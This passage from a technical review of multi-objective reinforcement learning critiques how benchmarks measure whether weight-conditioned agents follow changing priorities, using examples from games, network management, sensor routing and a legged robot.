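| Snake | MOPPO with weights | 1.0214 | 1.971 | 0.783 | Food −0.160, remains −0.655\*, survival 0.959\* |
| Tetris | PPO | 0.1268 | 5.680 | 0.651 | |
| Tetris | MOPPO, no weights | 0.1181 | 5.706 | 0.646 | |
| Tetris | MOPPO with weights | 0.4284 | 5.817 | 0.716 | Combos 0.874\*, drops 0.733\*, rotations 0.695\* |

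In MOBA and Snake, PPO has the highest hypervolume and expected utility, although it does not receive the weights as input. The agent conditioned on the weights has the worst sparsity score in every game. De las Heras Molins and colleagues conclude that the usual scores fail to measure controllability.

The correlations also show that the conditioned agent in Snake does not follow all of its weights. It avoids collisions almost exactly in line with the weight on them, but it eats fewer remains as the weight on remains goes up. The paper suggests that the design of the rewards may be the cause. One possible explanation is that the reward for eating remains is only a hundredth of the penalty for a collision, so an agent trained to eat them learns slowly, while a snake whose weights favor staying alive lives longer and comes across more of them.

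### How much the battle game tested

The example of the van that swaps its routes proves that the paper's conclusion is right in principle, but the MOBA result is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

The returns in each game run from 0, the worst that any agent obtained on an objective, to 1, the best. The reference point lies 0.1 below the worst. The largest possible hypervolume is therefore

$$1.1^3=1.331$$

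PPO's 1.3302 is only 0.0008 short of this. The possible results that reach at least 0.9 on all three objectives form a cube of volume $0.1^3=0.001$. The cube is larger than the missing volume, so at least one of PPO's results must lie inside it, close to the best observed return on survival, experience and towers at once.

That leaves little conflict between the objectives among the results these agents reached, though an agent specialized in one objective might have done better. As in the example of a van whose ring road returned (10, 10), PPO could ignore the weights and still have low regret. By regret, it was the more robust agent in this game, so its first place on hypervolume and expected utility was justified. The result may reflect the environment as much as the scores.

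The penalty for dying exists only in the multi-objective version of MOBA, so PPO apparently trained without it. If the penalty was also switched off when the code logged PPO's deaths, PPO would get a perfect survival score however often it died. Whether this happened needs to be checked in the published code.

PPO also differs from conditioned MOPPO in more than the weight input. The two versions of MOPPO are a closer comparison, and the conditioned one scores higher on hypervolume, expected utility and cosine similarity in all three games, though some margins are small, such as 1.690 against 1.648 in MOBA. Still, the table mainly shows that these scores reflect both skill and responsiveness to the weights, so a strong player that ignores the weights can outscore a weaker one that follows them.

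Tetris is the game with the clearest conflict, and the conditioned agent ranks first there on all three of those scores. But following the weights raised utility by about 2% at most, since the conditioned agent's realized utility can't exceed its expected utility of 5.817, and the version without weights reached 5.706. The reward scales probably explain the small gain. PPO's three returns add up to about 17. At the game's discount factor of 0.995, even a quick drop on every step would contribute only 4, so most of the total must come from clearing lines.

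De las Heras Molins and colleagues kept the best of the 30 runs, judged by performance in the game and by return under uniform weights. This favors agents that do well at equal weights over agents that respond strongly at extreme weights. Because the agents were selected this way, the asterisks show how those agents respond across 30 weight vectors, not how reliably the algorithm produces such agents.

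### A switch in the middle of Tetris

In a separate demonstration, the conditioned agent played one 1,000-step episode of Tetris, which lasted about a minute. Quick drops and combos shared the weight equally for the first 500 steps, then all the weight moved to rotation.

The agent soon began rotating pieces much more often, without retraining. The rewards changed after a short delay, which the paper attributes to the network's memory layer because it carries over information from earlier steps.

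This result is encouraging, but it comes from one episode with one very large change, and the new task is easy to start from almost any position. The paper presents it as an illustration and doesn't calculate regret. A stricter test would save the position at step 500, train an agent for rotation from positions like it, and compare the two agents over the remaining steps. It would also include smaller changes, where the right response is harder to see.

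### GraphAllocBench

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark built specifically for weight-conditioned agents. The agent runs a simulated city with limited resources, such as water, food and labor. Each demand, such as a food bank, needs a particular set of these resources. At each step, the agent adds one unit of production for a demand, removes one, or does nothing. The objectives are mathematical functions of the amounts produced, so designers can choose how smooth or awkward to make them.

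The simplest of the 19 problems has two demands and two smooth objectives. Others have sudden jumps in reward, up to five objectives, or 100 demands. In some, an objective gives no reward until production passes a threshold, so an agent that tries to compromise between objectives can use resources for no reward.

Jiang and colleagues add two scores to hypervolume. The proportion of non-dominated solutions, or PNDS, is the share of the agent's results, one per test weight vector, that none of its other results dominates. The ordering score is a form of rank correlation. The test raises the weight on one objective from 0 to 1, fills in the other weights at random, and records the returns $J$ on that objective in order. Each such sweep scores

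$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\operatorname{Spearman}(J,\operatorname{sorted}(J))+1\big)$$

and the ordering score is the average over all sweeps and objectives.

Unlike the per-objective correlation, this measure runs from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relation. It also averages across objectives, which hides differences between them. The three correlations from Snake average 0.048, which would become 0.52 on this scale, close to no relation, although the agent follows one weight almost perfectly and responds to another in reverse.

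The third difference is that the formula compares the returns with a sorted copy of themselves instead of with the weights. An agent whose return stays level for a while and then rises gets a perfect score, which is fair if the best policy is the same throughout the level stretch. But the paper's algorithm also gives a 1 to any sweep in which the return never changes, so the van that always takes the ring road would get a perfect ordering score. Its PNDS would also be perfect, since identical results don't dominate each other.

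*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on training language models for several objectives, describes a similar problem with its "preference gap", the spread between the best-served and worst-served weights. The gap can be small because the policy ignores the weights, so the paper uses it together with the return at the worst-served weights.

On the 16 smaller problems, Jiang and colleagues compared four methods with five seeds each. Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on ten problems. Their PPO-based agent had the best PNDS most often, and the two methods were about equal on the ordering score. A method can do very well on one score and very badly on another. On one five-objective problem with sparse rewards, PD-MORL responded to the weights in roughly the right order, with the best ordering score of 0.838, but achieved almost nothing, with a hypervolume only 1.3% of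 the ideal.

The reverse is true of the three largest problems, where Jiang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with networks designed for graphs. The table includes the graph network with the highest hypervolume.

| Problem | Network | Hypervolume (millions) | PNDS | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | Ordinary | 3.3 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 6a | Graph | 12.9 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 6b | Ordinary | 3.1 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
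| 6b | Graph | 12.7 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 6c | Ordinary | 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 6c | Graph | 30.2 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The graph network has four to five times the hypervolume of the ordinary network but follows the weights less closely. Converted to the usual correlation scale, its ordering scores are 0.30 to 0.36, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for the ordinary network. Both agents receive the weights, so this comparison is better evidence than the MOBA result that hypervolume can hide a loss of control. A user might still prefer the graph network, since a large gain in every objective could outweigh a poor response to the weights. Measuring realized utility would help show which agent serves the user better.

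### When rank correlation misleads

A perfect agent can have a low correlation if one weight region is wide. Suppose there are two objectives and evenly spaced test weights, and let $t_i$ be the share of weights for which policy $i$ is best. A perfect agent's correlation is then

$$\rho=\sqrt{1-\sum_i t_i^3}$$

A perfect agent's correlation is 0.96 on the convex Deep Sea Treasure map but only 0.58 on the original map, where the deepest treasure is best for 87% of weights. Correlations are much less comparable between environments than between agents in one environment. Although the Tetris agent's lowest correlation is higher than 0.58, this does not show that it follows its weights better than a perfect Deep Sea Treasure agent.

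With three or more objectives, the right amount of one also depends on the weights of the others. In Minecart, suppose the weights are 0.40 for ore 1, 0.10 for ore 2 and 0.50 for fuel. Ignoring the fuel used for driving, the cart should fill up with ore 1. If the weights change to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, it should bring back only ore 2. The right amount of ore 1 falls from 1.5 to zero even though its weight has risen, so an agent that responds correctly is marked down.

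*One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by raising one weight while keeping the others in fixed proportion. Under linear utility, an optimal agent's return on the chosen objective never falls as its weight rises in this way, so a clear fall is a real mistake by the agent.

Correlation is also unreliable when objectives rise together. If the same policy is nearly the best for every weight vector, the returns differ mostly by chance, so their ranks are mostly random too. The correlation of 0.056 for towers in MOBA could mean that the agent ignores the weight on towers, or that destroying towers is worthwhile under almost any weights because a single tower earns 4.53.

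Finally, ranks don't measure the size of the response. Huang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with five style objectives, such as arm swing and energy use. They measured how much each return changed when its own weight changed, and how much the other returns changed with it. One version combined the objectives into a single reward before learning, and another kept them separate until later in the update. The two versions had similar rank accuracy (0.85 and 0.81), which is the share of pairs of weights that put the returns in the right order. But the single-reward version responded about twice as strongly (0.454 against 0.232) and disturbed the other objectives more than twice as much (0.285 against 0.108).

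Their measure of strength averages the slope over evenly spaced weights. This equals the difference between the last return and the first, divided by the range of weights, so it does not depend on the returns in between. On energy, the curves of all the versions came together by a weight of about 0.4, so the full response curve is more useful for choosing a weight than either the slope or the rank.

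## How priorities change in deployed systems, and what the benchmarks leave out

In most of the benchmarks so far, a researcher draws the weights at random and gives them to the agent. In a working system, the weights come from an operator, an engineer or another program, and they usually change for a reason. Three studies from 2025 are based on practical uses of this kind, but only one ran its agent on a physical machine.

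### An internet provider's network

An internet provider wants traffic to arrive quickly but also to run as little equipment as possible. Heo, Rim and Choi (2025) argue in *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management* that the balance between these goals should shift when a server fails. The failed server's traffic could overload other servers and shut them down too, so the provider may accept slower service for a while.

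Their agent adds and removes firewalls, proxies and similar functions, which run as software on the provider's servers. Its reward is

$$R=-\frac{\text{average delay}}{\text{delay limit}}-\alpha N$$

where $N$ is the number of these functions running. The operator sets $\alpha$, while the weight on delay stays at 1. A second agent also manages electricity, with a weight $\beta$ on power use.

Heo and colleagues wanted training to cover the effects of $\alpha$ evenly. They first trained agents at six fixed values from 0 to 0.05 and counted how many functions each one ran. The number above the minimum, $V$, fell roughly exponentially as $\alpha$ rose. If every level of $V$ is to be equally common in training, $\alpha$ has to follow an exponential distribution:

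$$V=V_{\max}e^{-\lambda\alpha}\;\Rightarrow\; p(\alpha)=\frac{1}{V_{\max}}\left|\frac{dV}{d\alpha}\right|=\lambda e^{-\lambda\alpha}$$

On one of the two simulated networks, $\lambda$ was about 145, so half of the effect occurs by $\alpha\approx 0.005$. An agent trained on values of $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.05 would spend about 90% of its training above that point, on the remaining half of the effect.

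The comparison of the two distributions used 14,736 samples of simulated traffic per network, with a tenth kept for testing. The agent trained on the exponential distribution matched or beat agents trained for each fixed $\alpha$, while the uniform agent did poorly at small values of $\alpha$. When each agent was tested on the other's distribution, the uniform agent's scores fell a lot and the exponential agent's fell only slightly. This is good evidence that uniform draws can be a bad choice for training. But the scores are standardized within each test, so they don't show how much service the provider would lose, or how much more equipment it would need, with a worse agent.

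The power test also seems to contain an error. The fitted rate for $\beta$ is 42.51, but the test values, which go up to 0.0191, match a rate of 241.05, which is the fitted rate for $\alpha$ on the other network. If the printed values are right, the test covered only about the lower 56% of the power weights that the agent trained on.

In a final scenario, Heo and colleagues changed $\alpha$ by hand to represent a server failure. The agent cut back on functions and restored them after the server restarted, while agents trained on fixed weights did not change their behavior. Heo and colleagues describe changing only $\alpha$, but a real failure would also change the network. BEAVER and similar benchmarks begin to test both kinds of change together.

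The exponential distribution describes which weights are useful for training, not how often operators change their minds. None of the data comes from operators.

### Sensors with small batteries

*Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning* (Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon, 2025) studies packet routing in a simulated network of 100 battery-powered sensors. Routine readings should use little energy, but an emergency alert has to arrive even if it drains the batteries. A decision-maker sets the balance between these goals with a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In the tests, $\beta$ changed either after every packet or after every 1,000, with five runs of each experiment. No event in the simulation triggered these changes, and the paper uses emergencies only to motivate the problem.

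Each sensor keeps a table of values for each of several settings of $\beta$ and updates all of them whenever it forwards a packet. When $\beta$ falls between two settings, the sensor blends the two nearest tables. Vaishnav and colleagues prove that the blended values are wrong by at most

$$\varepsilon+\Gamma(H+1)(\beta_{\text{high}}-\beta_{\text{low}})$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the learned tables, $\Gamma$ is the largest difference between the two rewards in one step, and $H$ is the longest expected journey. More tables therefore mean a smaller error. However, the blending formula they print is the wrong way round. With tables for 0.2 and 0.4 and a $\beta$ of 0.39, it puts 95% of the weight on the table for 0.2. The proof still goes through, because the bound is loose enough to allow for this.

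When priorities changed every 1,000 packets, the agent earned 2.3 times as much total reward over 10,000 packets as a version that relearned from scratch after each change. Its reward was 5 to 17 times that of five other protocols, but that comparison is less informative because three of them focus on energy and don't account for delivery, so they were bound to do badly whenever delivery mattered.

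According to the abstract, the agent used up to 80–90% less energy than the alternatives. Over the whole run, though, it used only 3–5% less than two of the energy-saving protocols. It also delivered about 3.5 times as many packets as those two, which seems a better argument for it than the 80–90% figure.

A more basic problem is that the meaning of $\beta$ is inconsistent. In the definition of the task, a higher $\beta$ favors saving energy, but in the training procedure it favors delivery. The setup also describes 0.1 as the setting for urgent packets, while the discussion of results treats 0.1 and 0.2 as favoring energy. This may be only a writing error, but if the code has the same inconsistency, the network would favor saving energy over delivering packets during an emergency.

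### A robot with adjustable weights

In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to copy recorded human movements under seven objectives, such as matching foot position, matching speed, and moving smoothly. They drew the weights uniformly at random and kept them fixed during each episode. Training took about five days per character, after which an engineer could change the weights while the character moved.

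They tried this on a physical two-legged robot with 20 joints. During a dance, the real robot jittered more than the simulated one, and raising the weight on smoothness reduced the jitter. A double pirouette needed a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up the spin, and a higher weight on smoothness at the end. Finding these weights took about a day of experiments on the robot, while retraining would have taken five days for every attempt.

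This is rare evidence from a physical system that an agent trained with fixed weights can cope with new ones in the middle of a movement. However, the demonstration included no success rate or measure of regret.

The engineers also wanted the same thing, a good dance, before and after they raised the weight on smoothness. They raised it because the simulator had understated the jitter. Regret under the chosen weights would be a poor measure of success here, because the engineers used the weights to correct the robot's behavior.

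Alegre and colleagues also trained a second network to choose the weights from moment to moment, rewarding it for movements that looked like the recordings. In simulation, the average joint error was 10.02 degrees with equal weights and 9.55 with the network's weights, about 5% lower. A comparison with the best fixed weights would show how much of this gain came from changing the weights over time.

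### Hearing about new weights late

The benchmarks usually give the agent its new weights immediately. Suppose the weight on speed for the delivery van rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but the driver hears about it three trips later. Even a driver who has learned every route perfectly will keep to the back roads until then and lose 6.4 on each trip, 19.2 in all. In a sensor network, each sensor on a packet's path needs the new weights, so an alert could travel halfway under emergency settings and then reach a sensor that is still saving energy.

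A basic test can reasonably leave out this delay because, if the agent knows the weights, any regret comes from what it learned or how it acts. Researchers can study the delay separately.

An agent could also infer the new weights itself. Cao and colleagues tested such an agent on queues, mazes and continuous control tasks in which events changed the objectives, and it did better after the changes than agents with fixed weights. This approach suits systems where observable events, such as a server failure, hint at the new priorities. It can't help when a manager changes their mind and nothing observable happens. In Super Mario, even an agent that tried out different weights often failed to identify the hidden objective from its reward.

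### Teachers who disagree

Sometimes nobody can state the weights. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) trains an agent from several teachers who want different things. Each teacher compares pairs of short clips and picks the better one. The agent learns a separate reward model for each teacher, then trains six policies that balance the teachers' preferences differently. Users choose one of the six.

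In the main tests, the teachers are computer programs. Teacher $j$ prefers clips with a higher total of

$$u_j=\boldsymbol{\omega}_j\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$ is a fixed weight vector and $\mathbf{r}$ is the environment's reward vector. So the teachers still have linear utility and never change their minds. The main version of the algorithm even receives $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$ as an input. Adikari and colleagues report that a version without it also learned effective compromises, and this is the more relevant result for weights that nobody states.

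Over five seeds, LEMUR's hypervolume on the hopper was 3.67 million, compared with 2.27 million for a method that trains one reward model on both teachers' answers. On the lunar lander, the half-cheetah and a task where a robot arm closes a drawer, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

The learning curves look better than this, with LEMUR's returns on both teachers' objectives close to those of an agent that knows the true rewards. But each teacher's score is the best return from any of the six policies, so both scores could be high even if no single policy satisfies both teachers. This scoring is fair if each teacher can pick a policy, but not if they have to share one robot.

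Adikari and colleagues also trained a half-cheetah from their own answers, each giving 200 comparisons in under half an hour. This shows that the method can run on human feedback, but people who know the algorithm are probably easier to learn from than ordinary users.

### Changes that are rare, uneven or predictable

The van that always takes the ring road has a mean regret of 1.125 under uniform weights, but in a fleet where the weight on speed is 0.9 half the time and 0.1 otherwise, its regret would be 2.2. Researchers can deal with much of this by publishing the regret at each test weight, so that a user can average the figures over the priorities they expect. (They would also need the reward scales.)

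The timing of changes is harder to fix afterwards. In *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*, Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa propose to treat the weights as part of the state. The agent then learns how its priorities tend to move, just as it learns how the environment responds to its actions. The value of being in state $s$ with weights $\mathbf{w}$ becomes

$$V(s,\mathbf{w})=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}+\gamma V(s',\mathbf{w}')\big]$$

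where both the next state $s'$ and the next weights $\mathbf{w}'$ can be random. Fixed weights are the special case in which $\mathbf{w}'$ always equals $\mathbf{w}$.

An agent of this kind can prepare for a change. Suppose a trip has two halves, and each half earns half of the route's usual scores. The motorway has no exits, but a van on the ring road can turn off onto the back roads halfway. The weight on speed is 0.7 now and will drop to 0.2 halfway with probability $p$. The expected utilities are

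$$\text{motorway: } 7.6-2p,\qquad \text{ring road: } 7+0.7p$$

If $p$ is above about 0.22, the van should start on the ring road, even though the motorway is better under the current weights. An agent trained only with fixed weights would take the motorway and get stuck there, and a test with fixed weights would not reveal the mistake.

This approach requires knowing how the priorities change or estimating it from past changes, which may be scarce for rare emergencies. *Time-Consistent Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via a Bellman–Isaacs Weight-Adversary Recursion* (2026) instead models an adversary that shifts the weights step by step during an episode and is penalized for abrupt shifts. *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences and Preference-Free Exploration* (2026) studies weights that can change from one trial to the next. Neither relies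 on drawing weights uniformly. However, preparing for an adversary can make an agent too cautious if the real changes are mild, so the penalty for abrupt shifts needs to be chosen carefully.

### Utility that isn't a weighted sum

Someone who needs a speed score of at least 8 and otherwise wants to save fuel should take route D, which linear weights never select. An agent could have zero regret on every benchmark that uses linear utility and still be unable to serve this person.

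Random outcomes add another difficulty. Suppose a user judges a return by the lower of its two scores, because they want both objectives to do reasonably well. They can choose between a lottery that returns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and an option that always returns (1, 1).

| Policy | Average return | Utility of the average return | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
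| Safe option | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The lottery is better by the first measure and worse by the second. The first suits someone who cares about the total over many episodes, such as a company with a large fleet, and the second suits someone for whom each individual outcome matters. The benchmarks use linear utility, under which the two measures are always equal, so the choice between them doesn't affect the results.

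Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, use the same lottery to show why their agent has to keep measuring its rewards after deployment, even when it has finished learning. After the lottery, the agent can add either (4, 0) or (0, 4). If it knows which one it has already received, it can choose the other and get a utility of 4 every time. Without that information, it guesses right half the time and averages 2. A robot whose rewards were measured with thermal cameras or motion capture in the laboratory may not have that equipment in a customer's home.

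Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. In this example, though, the model would predict the average, (2, 2), whichever outcome occurred. If a safe route to (3, 3) also exists, it becomes the best choice for an agent that can't see its rewards. They advise training the agent on predicted rewards from the start if the real ones won't be available later.

Some environments already test non-linear utility. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) uses Space Traders, a small problem with random outcomes and nine deterministic policies. The agent has to maximize the utility of its average return. This is hard for methods that decide one state at a time, because the best choice in one state can depend on what happens in episodes that never reach it. Giving the agent statistics from across episodes helped, but it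 still missed the best policy in some runs. Another method was guaranteed to find the best policy but couldn't scale to larger problems. These tests keep the utility function fixed, so they don't measure how well an agent would adapt when a user's minimum requirements change.

Linear utility makes the optimum easy to define and compute, which is the best argument for it, and it is exactly right for cases like Minecart's prices.

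### Objectives that nobody listed

The weights can cover only objectives in the reward vector. Suppose residents complain about vans on the back roads, and the manager now cares equally about fuel and quietness, and not at all about speed. For quietness, the motorway scores 9, the ring road 8 and the back roads 1. The van accepts weights only for speed and fuel, so all the weight goes on fuel and it takes the back roads. The true utility of that route is 5.5, compared with 7.5 for the ring road, but a benchmark would still record zero regret because it would count only speed and fuel.

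The obvious remedy is to add the missing objective and retrain the agent. Until then, adjusting the weights on the existing objectives may be enough. AMOR's second network adjusted the weights on seven objectives to work toward a goal that wasn't among them. The van's manager could do the same by giving speed and fuel equal weight, which sends the van to the ring road. This works only if the agent already has a suitable behavior and someone notices what is missing.

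People's comparisons might help reveal missing objectives. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert label two options as incomparable when each is better in some way, whereas most methods discard such answers. But they too assume the number of objectives is known. They point out that finding the smallest number that explains a set of comparisons is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

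### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A faulty reward can be harmless until the weights change. Suppose the van's fuel meter misses the fuel it burns while idling, so the back roads get a fuel score of 10 when they should get 5. With a weight of 0.7 on speed, the van takes the motorway and the error has no effect. When that weight drops to 0.3, the van follows the new weights perfectly and so takes the back roads, which have a measured utility of 7.6. Their true utility is 4.1, compared with 7 for the ring road.

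Learned rewards carry the same risk. The rank correlation between LEMUR's reward models and the true rewards was 0.945 on the hopper but only 0.520 on the drawer task. A policy could respond correctly to every weight on the learned rewards and still behave in ways the teachers don't want.

This error is not a failure of the agent, and a benchmark that tests how well agents follow weights can reasonably take its rewards as given. But the people who deploy the agent should check real outcomes at several weights, including extreme ones, because a check at the usual weights could miss the error.

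### Why simple benchmarks are still useful

None of the three applied studies reports regret. Heo and colleagues report standardized rewards, Vaishnav and colleagues compare totals with those of other protocols, and AMOR's error is the distance from a recorded movement. Poor performance in such a test could be due to the weights, the simulator or the rewards. An agent may also do well simply because the alternatives were weak.

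A small environment avoids most of this confusion. Suppose the weight on treasure drops from 0.8 to 0.1 on the convex Deep Sea Treasure map. An agent that receives the new weights one episode late will go to the deepest treasure and have a regret of exactly 13.9. An agent that receives them on time and still goes there has failed to follow its weights. Researchers could add delays, missing objectives or faulty rewards one at a time and calculate how much regret each one causes.

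The same approach would settle the confusion over $\beta$ in the sensor network. A researcher could work out the best route for each $\beta$ by hand on a network of five or six sensors, then send one urgent packet to check whether the code had the weights reversed.
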